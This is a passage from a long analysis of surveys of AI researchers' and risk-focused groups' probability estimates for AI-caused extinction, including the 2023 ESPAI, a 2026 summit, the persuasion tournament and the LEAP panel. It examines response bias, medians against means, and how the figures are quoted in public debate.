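The samples differ in who received the surveys and who replied, so these comparisons are rough. It would be better to ask the same researchers for both a probability and their main worries, allowing more than one worry. If those who answered 50% named extinction much more often than those who answered 10%, their numbers would at least reflect real differences in concern. Rethink Priorities (2024) allowed several answers in this way when it asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years.

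## Who gives the high answers

Even sincere high answers could come from an unrepresentative group. Some AI safety researchers publish at the same conferences as other AI researchers, and they may have been more willing than most to take the survey. If they gave most of the high answers, comparing the high-estimate minority with a risk-focused group would largely mean comparing safety researchers with other safety researchers.

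The 2023 ESPAI asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but not whether they worked on safety. AI Impacts lists the five possible answers, each with an example, such as "I can't remember thinking about this" for "very little" and "This has been a particular interest of mine" for "a great deal".

### How much the specialists could explain

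Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". This is a rough upper limit on the safety community's share of the sample, because someone who works on the subject is unlikely to choose a lower answer. The actual share is probably smaller, since a researcher can be very interested in the subject without working on it or worrying about it.

Suppose that every one of these people gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance on the general question, where 47% of all respondents did so. The share among everyone else would then be:

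(47% − 10.3%) ÷ 89.7% = 40.9%

About 41% of the remaining respondents would still belong to the high-estimate minority, so the specialists cannot make up most of it, whatever they answered.

The same calculation for the mean is less reassuring. If all the specialists had answered 100%, the others would average only 6.6%:

(16.2% − 10.3%) ÷ 89.7% = 6.6%

That case is impossible, however, because it would produce a standard deviation of at least 28 points, and the actual figure is 23. With a standard deviation of 23, the specialists could average at most about 84%, and the others would then average at least 8.4%. A more believable average for worried specialists is 50%, which would put the others at 12.3%. A small group of specialists could therefore raise the mean by several points, but it could not explain the size of the high-estimate minority.

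### Answers by amount of thought

About 23% of respondents (621 people) had thought little or very little about the subject, and 41% (1,113 people) had thought about it a lot or a great deal. On the three direct questions combined, the median answer was 5% in the first group and 9% in the second.

Groups with similar medians can have very different tails, but a median of 9% means that no more than half of the people who had thought a lot answered 10% or more. Across the three direct questions, about 47% of all respondents answered 10% or more, so at least 44% of everyone else must have done so too. This bound is tighter than the one for specialists, and it needs no assumption about what anybody would have answered.

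Grace and colleagues also published a table showing how many respondents gave answers above certain thresholds on the long-run impact question, grouped by how much they had thought about the subject. The table seems to contain a mistake. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave the worst outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little, and in the caption they conclude that concern is concentrated among people who have studied the subject. But another table in the same appendix gives the first group a median of 5% for the worst outcome, so 71% of them can't have answered more than 10%.

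The same group's figures for the *best* outcome also conflict. Only 41% supposedly gave it more than 10%, yet the group's median for it was 15%. Swapping the 71% and the 41% removes both conflicts. The swap also fits the overall result, in which 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 10%. If that share was 41% in this group and 34% in the other, it would have to be about 37% among the people in between, who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. If it was 71% in this group, the middle group's share would have to be about 3%, which makes no sense when both other groups are far higher.

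| Thought given to the subject | Share of respondents | Median, direct questions | Share giving at least 10%, long-run impact question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or very little | 23% | 5% | 34% |
| A moderate amount | About 36% | – | About 37% (inferred) |
| A lot or a great deal | 41% | 9% | 41% (assuming the swap) |

The swap is also consistent with Grace's remark that people who had thought more gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, but it remains an inference until someone checks it against the survey's anonymised data.

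If it is right, then a third of the researchers who had discussed the subject a few times at most gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more. These researchers are ordinary members of the field and very unlikely to belong to the AI safety community, though their answers may well be less considered than those of the specialists.

Grace and colleagues published no group means for the risk questions, so it is unclear whether the highest answers, such as 50% and above, are also spread this evenly. Anyone could check fairly easily by analysing the responses with the open-source code that AI Impacts introduced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

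### Seniority, region, sector and gender

High estimates are a little rarer among senior researchers by some measures, but the difference should be much larger if people grew out of these views. The published figures use a threshold of 5% on the long-run impact question, which captures researchers who take the worst outcome at all seriously, so they don't show who belongs to the high-estimate minority.

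| Group | Share giving the worst outcome at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| In current field for 5 years or more | 54.4% |
| In current field for 10 years or more | 51.4% |
| In current field for 20 years or more | 48.0% |

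Citations make almost no difference, and time in the field makes some difference, but nearly half of the people with at least 20 years' experience still gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more. The table somewhat understates the contrast between newcomers and veterans because people with 20 years in the field are also counted among those with five.

Region matters more on the direct questions. Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia had a median of 10%, while those from North America and Europe had medians of 5%. As on the loss-of-control question, a doubled median may reflect only a modest difference in opinion. About 39% of respondents with a known region studied in Asia. At least half of them must have answered 10% or more, so at most about 45% of the others did. On the long-run impact question, the median for the worst outcome was 5% in every region.

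This pattern counts against the idea that fans of the survey's organisers drove up the results. Grace argues that people educated in the United States would be more likely to recognise the organisers than people educated in Asia, and that people in industry would probably be more likely to recognise them than academics. But people educated in Asia gave higher answers, and the median was 5% in both academia and industry.

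Women generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. They made up about a tenth of the people contacted, so they have little effect on the overall figures.

### The people who did not respond

These comparisons cover only people who took the survey, and 85% of those contacted did not. High estimates could be equally common in every group of respondents and still be much less common in the field as a whole.

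People who started the survey but didn't finish it are the easiest to account for. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% never reached the extinction questions and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped them. Including their answers, the median would still be 5%. On the general question, the share of respondents who gave 10% or more would fall from 47% to about 42%.

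Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so most of them probably left for other reasons. On the very pessimistic assumption that all of them would have answered below 10%, and that the worst case above also held, the share would drop to 36%, still a large minority of those who opened the survey.

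The remaining 15,000 or so people never opened the survey, so they knew only what the vague invitation told them, if they read it. Grace thinks that safety researchers are probably overrepresented, because people in that community often know about the survey and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. She doubts that many others recognised the organisers. In 2022 she tried invitations with no logo and invitations with the logos of several organisations, including AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Response rates before reminders were 8% to 9% for every combination. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

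Some researchers avoid the survey on principle, as Thomas Dietterich did. In 2024 Grace provided a link where people who didn't want to take part could explain why. Twelve people out of tens of thousands did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, like support for slowing AI down. Grace says this could suggest that about 10% of non-respondents have similar reasons, although she thinks that unlikely. If 10% did, and all of them would have answered below 10%, the 47% would fall to 43%, assuming no other bias.

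### Which groups responded less

The team also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Correcting for these differences would probably not change much. Even if no woman had answered 10% or more, giving women their proper weight would lower the 47% by only about two points. Correcting for region would raise the figures slightly, because people from Asia gave higher answers and were less likely to respond. For industry and seniority, the published answers differ too little to suggest a large correction, but without means by group, it is hard to be sure about the tails.

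This kind of correction can adjust only for traits that the team could look up, so it can't account for any tendency of worried academics to respond more often than others of the same age, gender and region.

### How strong the bias would have to be

This is the worry that a critic raised under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results. The critic thought that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey, and noted that many medical journals reject surveys with response rates below 60%. Another commenter asked how large the bias was supposed to be and worked through an example. Suppose 40% of respondents answer 10% or more, but such people are three times as likely to respond as everyone else. The commenter put the true share at roughly 20%. The exact figure comes from dividing the high group by three before calculating its share:

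true share = (40% ÷ 3) ÷ (40% ÷ 3 + 60%) = 18%

The next table extends the calculation to other strengths of bias. The last column is for the general question and uses the earlier example's assumption that respondents who answered 10% or more average 31% and the rest average about 3%.

| How likely people at 10% or more are to respond, relative to others | Their response rate and that of others | True share if the survey found 40% | True share if the survey found 47% | True mean |
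|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 12% and 19% | 50% | 57% | 19% |
| Equally likely | 15% and 15% | 40% | 47% | 16% |
| 1.5 times | 19% and 13% | 31% | 37% | 13% |
| Twice | 23% and 11% | 25% | 31% | 12% |
| Three times | 31% and 10% | 18% | 23% | 9% |

A threefold difference in response rates would require 31% of the worried researchers and only 10% of the others to answer an email about "the future of AI progress". The commenter found that implausibly large and would have been surprised even by a twofold difference. The biggest differences in response rates between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were around 1.5-fold, and an opinion that the invitation doesn't mention should affect whether people respond less than being busy or well paid does. The $50 payment also gives people a reason to respond that is unrelated to their views.

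As the critic replied, a response rate of 15% can't rule out serious bias, but it doesn't show that there was any. The bias could also run the other way, if worried researchers are more tired of the subject or less willing to help with a survey about progress. It seems reasonable to allow for a difference in response rates of up to about 1.5-fold in either direction, which would put the true share on the general question between 37% and 57%.

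The answers of people who had barely thought about the subject provide some further support. On the long-run impact question, 34% of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, only four percentage points below the figure for the whole sample. Concern about AI risk can hardly have drawn them to the survey, so this bias should be weakest among them, though they might differ from non-respondents in other ways.

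Grace uses the same group to defend the median, but her argument doesn't extend to the mean. The median stays at 5% without the respondents who had given the subject even a moderate amount of thought, so she concludes that highly motivated people are not responsible for it.

The median is also less secure than she suggests. On the long-run impact question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as those with estimates below 5%, fewer than half of all researchers would hold it, and the true median would be below 5%. Response bias would have to be much stronger to make the high-estimate minority negligible than to move the median.

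The best way to settle the matter would be to vary the response rate and see whether the answers change. The critic suggested inviting about 4,000 researchers and offering them $100 each. A member of the survey team replied that the team had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Grace still lists paying some people much more than $50 as a way to measure the bias. If a group with a 40% response rate gave the same answers as one with a 15% rate, the critic's objection would be much weaker.

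### A sample that did select itself

The surveys at the Harvard event in March 2026 show how people answer when they come because of the subject. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a public lecture there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* with one co-author. About 180 people attended the lecture, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after.

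Before the talk began, the audience's mean estimate was already 50.5%, and 57% of them put the risk at 40% or higher. At most about a quarter of respondents to the ESPAI's general question could have given an answer that high. The audience was also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers somewhat.

The audience's views on policy were just as unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. The groups differ in age and the surveys were two years apart, but choosing to attend a lecture with that title must explain much of the gap.

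Many ESPAI respondents gave very low answers, and their outlook was mostly hopeful. The sample therefore can't be made up mainly of people who took the survey to talk about extinction, though milder selection is still possible.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether knowledge of AI safety explains why some researchers give higher answers than others. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 of them (about 10%) responded. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI safety.

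Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

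These are clusters of opinions, which doesn't mean that the respondents fell into two camps. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 in size, which is compatible with most people being somewhere in the middle. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. That resembles the mixture of hope and fear in the ESPAI.

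Many respondents knew little about the ideas that safety researchers use. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

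| Belief | Agreement among those familiar with a concept | Agreement among the others |
|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off a misbehaving AI | 15% (scalable oversight) | 41% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 29% (instrumental convergence) | 41% |

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for around 5% of the variation in that opinion.

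The safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They were also more familiar with the concepts. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred respondents. Correlations calculated without the safety researchers would be useful.

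Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The concern could also come before the knowledge, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Friends or colleagues in the safety community could be the source of both the concern and the knowledge. Field acknowledges that self-selection is a further problem, because experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less likely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in the ESPAI's comparison by amount of thought.

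An experiment can distinguish between these explanations by giving people new information and checking whether their opinions change. Field randomly assigned respondents to one of four short readings. Three warned about risks from technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't discuss those risks. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the readings were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change opinions, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

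At Harvard, about an hour of talk and discussion had a larger effect. The average estimate rose by 12 points among people who had known only a little about the subject and by 3 points among those who had known a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. The event had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an advocate may feel some pressure to agree. Still, newcomers and experts had given similar estimates before the talk, so concern was not linked to familiarity in this audience at that point.

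Exposure to the arguments may raise some people's estimates, but nobody has shown that it explains the high answers in the field. The difference it could explain is also small. In the ESPAI, 41% of researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave high answers, compared with 34% of those who had hardly thought about it, and most of the disagreement was between researchers who had thought about it the same amount.

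## Comparing the field with risk-focused groups

Risk-focused groups have several times answered questions similar to those in surveys of AI researchers. Their median answers range from about 5% to 30%, depending on the group and the wording, so there is no single "community estimate" to compare with the field's answers.

### Three surveys of people who work on risk

The most recent survey is from February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody answered less than 5% or more than 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

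The attendees aren't a random sample of people who work on risk. One critic thought the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed groups that care about existential risk but think differently, including the people around MIRI and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of those groups were decently represented. Including more people from these groups could have raised or lowered the figures, since the people around MIRI tend to give very high estimates and academics probably don't.

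In May 2021, a MIRI employee sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 of them (38%) replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One asked about this happening as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%, with a mean of about 30%. The other asked about it happening as a result of AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%, with a mean of about 40%.

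Individual answers covered nearly the whole scale. One respondent gave about 2% on both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%. The organiser warned that knowing who wrote the survey, and that the writer considered the risk high, might have influenced some respondents.

A third survey, from about the same time, produced much lower figures from an overlapping set of organisations. Its 75 respondents gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23% for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.

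The answer format may explain part of the difference. Respondents to the 75-person survey picked from a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer look normal. Who was invited also mattered. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in the MIRI employee's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 75-person survey. But leaving out those five lowers the mean on the intentions question only from 40% to 35%, still well above 23%.

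### The closest match

The hundred-year question is the best ESPAI counterpart to the summit question, because both cover extinction and disempowerment and both set a time limit. This table uses the ESPAI quartiles inferred earlier from the published range.

| | ESPAI hundred-year question, 2023 | Summit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 655 | 59 |
| 25th percentile | 0.1% | 14% |
| Median | 5% | 25% |
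| 75th percentile | 20% | 50% |
| Mean | 14.4% | 34.1% |

The summit's median is five times the field's, but its mean is only 2.4 times the field's. With 59 answers, the summit's mean has a margin of error of about six points, so the ratio of the means could be from 1.9 to 2.8 before allowing for error in the ESPAI.

Switching from medians to means roughly halves the ratio between the two groups' answers but barely changes the gap in percentage points, which is 20 between the medians and 19.7 between the means. Both groups have a tail of high answers that lifts the mean about nine points above the median. Adding nine points to both 5% and 25% lowers their ratio without changing the difference.

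The two groups are equally far apart in percentage points whether we compare their medians or their means, which counts against the idea that the gap comes mostly from quoting medians. Expected losses depend on percentage points, so this is the difference that matters to someone deciding how much to spend on a precaution.

The wording also differs, since the summit question covers extinction from any cause, while the ESPAI question covers only AI. In a 2026 panel of experts on AI and its effects, the median member attributed about two thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI, assuming rapid progress. Applying that fraction to the summit's answers would give a median of about 17% and a mean of about 23%, or 3.3 and 1.6 times the field's. This correction is probably too large, because AI safety leaders are likely to attribute more than two thirds of the risk to AI.

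Two smaller differences should affect the answers in opposite ways. The summit's period ends in 2100 and is about 25 years shorter than the ESPAI's, which should lower the answers. But the organisers asked about "permanent" disempowerment without requiring it to be "severe", which should raise them. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

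The surveys are also more than two years apart, and the field may have become more worried since October 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate than the current one. In a newer survey of AI researchers, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These are different questions about policy, so the answers can't give a new probability, but they are consistent with rising concern.

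A modest rise in researchers' estimates would greatly reduce the ratio of the medians. If another tenth of researchers raised their answers to the hundred-year question from 5% to 10%, the field's median would rise to 10% and the summit's median would be only 2.5 times as high. The ratio of the means would barely change, from 2.4 to 2.3.

### Other pairings, and mismatched ones

The next table pairs each risk-focused survey with the ESPAI question closest to it.

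| Risk-focused survey | ESPAI question, 2023 | Ratio of medians | Ratio of means | Gap between medians | Gap between means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, before 2100 | Hundred-year | 5.0 | 2.4 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2021 survey, AI not doing what people intended | Loss-of-control | 3.0 | 2.1 | 20 points | 21 points |
| 75-person survey, no time limit | General | 2.0 | 1.4 | 5 points | 7 points |
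| 75-person survey, next 50 years | Hundred-year | 1.0 | 0.8 | None | −2 points |

The ratio of the risk-focused group's estimate to the field's is smaller for means than for medians in every row, while the gap in percentage points stays about the same. The choice of risk-focused group affects the comparison at least as much as the choice between median and mean. In the last row, the two groups have the same median and the field has the higher mean, though the field's question covered twice as long a period and was asked about three years later.

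The row for the 2021 survey probably overstates the gap. A future can be pleasant and still be drastically worse than the best one available, and several respondents said they were unsure whether to count such futures. Such futures would not count as extinction or severe disempowerment in the ESPAI.

Comparing a mean with a median can produce very different ratios. Dividing the summit's mean by the median for the hundred-year question gives 6.8, while dividing the summit's median by the mean for the loss-of-control question gives 1.3. Both calculations use correctly reported figures for an extinction-level outcome, so a reader who sees only the ratio is unlikely to notice the mismatch.

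### The claim and its premises

The claim that the reported gap is largely a gap between the field's median and its own high-estimate minority rests on three premises:

1. Many AI researchers give estimates as high as those of risk-focused groups.
2. These researchers account for most of the field's mean.
3. The groups differ mainly in how many such people they contain.

Many researchers give estimates in the summit's range. Three quarters of the attendees answered 14% or more. On the hundred-year question, 41% of researchers answered at least 10% and about a quarter answered at least 20%, so the share who answered at least 14% is between those two figures. At most about a quarter of researchers reached the summit's median of 25% on that question, and only 10% did on the long-run impact question.

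These shares amount to many people because the field is so much bigger. AI Impacts contacted 18,459 researchers in 2023. If a quarter of them would put the risk at 20% or more, that makes about 4,600 people. If such people were 1.5 times as likely as others to respond to the survey, the estimate falls to about 3,400, still many times the number of people at the summit.

The premise that high answers dominate the mean is true but doesn't prove much. Researchers who answered 10% or more contribute over three quarters of the hundred-year mean. Those who answered 20% or more contribute at least 60%, if the inferred quartiles are right. The same will be true of any sample in which half the people answer 5% or less: high answers will dominate its mean whether or not they resemble another group's answers.

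The real dispute is over the premise that the groups differ mainly in how many high estimators they contain. One way to test it is to imagine giving the field the summit's share of people at 10% or more, without changing what either kind of researcher believes. On the hundred-year question, the high-estimate minority averages around 30%, which leaves everybody else averaging about 3.6%. The field's mean would then be:

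new mean = share × 30% + (1 − share) × 3.6%

The summit's share isn't public, but its 25th percentile is 14%, so at least 76% of attendees must have answered 10% or more.

| Share at 10% or more | Field's mean with that share | Part of the gap in means it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 41% (actual field) | 14.4% | – |
| 76% (lowest possible at the summit) | 23.7% | 47% |
| 90% | 27.4% | 66% |
| 100% | 30% | 79% |

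The difference in proportions explains roughly half to four fifths of the gap. The rest comes from attendees giving higher numbers than the field's minority does. The gap can therefore fairly be called mainly a difference in proportions, though only just at the lower end of that range.

This calculation can't separate a different mix of people from a general shift in opinion. If every researcher became more worried, more of them would cross 10%, and the formula would treat that as a change in proportions. The quartiles are more informative. Multiplying every researcher's odds by 6.3 raises the field's median from 5% to the summit's 25%. The next table compares that shifted field with the actual field without the researchers below 10%.

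| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 14% | 25% | 50% | 34% |
| Field with everybody's odds multiplied by 6.3 | 0.6% | 25% | 61% | – |
| Field without answers below 10% | 10% to 20% | 20% or more | – | 27% to 34% |

The shifted field has far too many low answers, since a quarter of it would still be at 0.6% or less and nobody at the summit is below 5%. The field without its low answers fits quite well, although its mean is probably a little below the summit's. On these numbers, the attendees look much more like a subset of the field than a separate population with its own way of judging the risk. The missing quartile would be easy to fill in from the anonymised ESPAI data.

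The other risk-focused groups look less like the field's high-estimate minority. In 2021, only 11 of 19 researchers from leading AI safety organisations answered above 10% on the question about too little safety research, though the organiser had predicted that at least 80% of them would. In the 75-person survey, half answered 10% or less with no time limit, and half answered 5% or less for the next 50 years. Many people in these groups gave estimates that would be unremarkable at an ordinary machine learning conference.

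Those low answers are compatible with a difference in proportions, which can exist even if some people in a risk-focused group give low estimates. They are a bigger problem for the idea of "community-level" estimates. On the 2021 question about intentions, the five people from MIRI had a median of 70%, while respondents who named any other employer had a median of 26%, a difference of 44 points within the community. The 26% figure is only 16 points above the field's median on the loss-of-control question.

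### The typical researcher still differs

The two groups may still disagree. More than half of the surveyed researchers gave less than 10% on the hundred-year question, and about a quarter gave 0.1% or less, which is at most one-fiftieth of the lowest answer at the summit. A rough calculation from the quartiles suggests that a randomly chosen researcher would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen summit attendee only about one time in five.

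Groups can overlap and still differ on average. Many women are taller than many men, but men are taller on average. Saying that the summit simply has more high estimators restates the gap, because the typical researcher gives a low number exactly when most researchers do. The central claim is therefore much stronger as a correction to the belief that hardly anyone in the field shares the community's estimates than as a reason to think that the groups agree.

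Researchers' priorities also suggest that people who give similar estimates can have different outlooks. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI system may do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result nobody wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents generally didn't consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Most people in risk-focused groups have based their careers on the judgement that it is more valuable.

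Karanam's team at University College London ran a survey in which 3.4% of written answers named existential risk as the main worry. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam draws the stronger conclusion that researchers aren't concerned. That goes too far for a field in which so many people give estimates of at least 10%, given what an open question measures, as discussed earlier. But the result does suggest that most of the high-estimate minority would feel somewhat out of place at the summit.

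If the minority resembles the risk community in more than its high estimates, researchers who answer 20% or more should also share that community's views on timing and priorities, and people who move into safety work should have held high estimates before they moved. If the two groups share only their high estimates, those researchers' other views should match their colleagues', and newcomers to safety work should become more worried after joining. Nobody seems to have tracked researchers through such a move.

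The ESPAI data would allow part of this test now, because respondents who forecast HLMI also answered a question about extinction. In 2023, the field's combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The median attendee at the summit gave 2033 as the year with a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That is an easier milestone than HLMI, so some difference is expected. If researchers who put the chance of extinction at 20% or more also expect HLMI much earlier than their colleagues do, the case for a real resemblance would be stronger.

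### The persuasion tournament

One objection to all these pairings is that different organisations asked different questions in different years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the "1 in X" experiment, avoids this by putting the same questions to several groups at once. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it ran from June through October 2022.

Grace and colleagues report the tournament's median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals:

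| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

There were 88 superforecasters, about 30 AI experts and just 15 general existential-risk experts, which is why some of the intervals are so wide.

The tournament's 4.75% and the summit's 25% don't show that existential-risk experts became five times as worried in under four years, because the tournament's organisers defined extinction strictly, as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and didn't count disempowerment. Even within the tournament, the AI experts' median by 2100 was 3% for extinction but 12% for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median for that catastrophe was 2.13%. The AI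 experts' 3% also doesn't show that they were less worried than the ESPAI's respondents, who gave 5% for a broader outcome.

Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading others and for forecasting well. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked for decades, so the organisers scored long-range questions partly on how well people predicted one another's answers. The discussion did little to narrow the disagreement, and the median AI expert's final estimate was still about eight times the median superforecaster's. In the 2023 follow-up project, the sceptical and concerned groups' estimates also still differed by more than a factor of 100.

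The tournament shows that two well-informed groups can keep disagreeing even when the question, date and aggregate are the same. This supports the view that gaps between typical members of the two groups can be real. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, because the superforecasters were generalists and the organisers of the follow-up chose people who already disagreed strongly.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

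The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a panel that surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who come from industry, academia and elsewhere. Most are not AI researchers by the ESPAI's definition. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 expert respondents, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

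LEAP asked experts about AI catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, both if progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

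| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figures as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35% and 5% for the same outcome and dates. The 2026 panel is a different and broader group, so the lower figure for 2050 doesn't show that anyone became less worried. Even after the progress of the past few years, a typical expert on this mixed panel gives much lower numbers than a typical attendee at the summit, though the panel's numbers are for a different outcome and a shorter period.

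Different expectations about the speed of progress could also explain the gap in medians. The panel's estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, which is the same ratio as between the summit's median and the field's. Two people who agree on how dangerous rapid progress would be could still give very different overall estimates if only one of them expects it.

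Risk-focused people seem to expect faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The median forecast among summit attendees was 2033, although the definitions differ. But those who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates of the risk. The correlation was −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, so timing can't explain much of the disagreement among attendees.

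Superforecasters' answers are another reason to doubt that timing explains the whole disagreement. Superforecasters on LEAP expected artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than the experts did, with a median of 2047. They also thought it more likely that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, with a median of 70% compared with the experts' 62%. If they are still as sceptical about extinction as the tournament's superforecasters were in 2022, the two groups must disagree mostly about whether serious harm would grow into something humanity couldn't recover from.

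LEAP can also track changes in individuals' opinions, which the ESPAI can't do because its invitations go to whoever has published recently in each round. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Asking the same people the catastrophe question again would show whether their views on that risk are changing too.

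## How the figures are reported in public debate

An editor could accurately summarize the 1,321 answers to the ESPAI's general question in 2023 by writing that half of the surveyed researchers put the risk at 5% or less, that nearly half put it at 10% or more, or that their mean estimate was about one in six. The editor could also draw an optimistic headline from the long-run impact question, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. The most widely circulated statements are shortened versions of figures like these.

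| Common statement | What lies behind it | A fairer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers put the risk at 5% | Median, general question | The median surveyed researcher puts the risk of extinction or something as bad at 5% |
| Half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance | Median, loss-of-control question | Half of surveyed researchers give at least a 10% chance that uncontrolled AI causes extinction or something as bad |
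| Few researchers worry about extinction | Share of people naming it as their one main worry | Few surveyed researchers name extinction as their main worry about AI |

The statements about 5% and about half of researchers are both medians. They sound like rival findings because they draw on different questions and are worded differently. A writer could equally say that half of researchers see at least a 5% risk from AI, and that researchers put the risk from losing control of it at 10%.

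### "Researchers put the risk at 5%"

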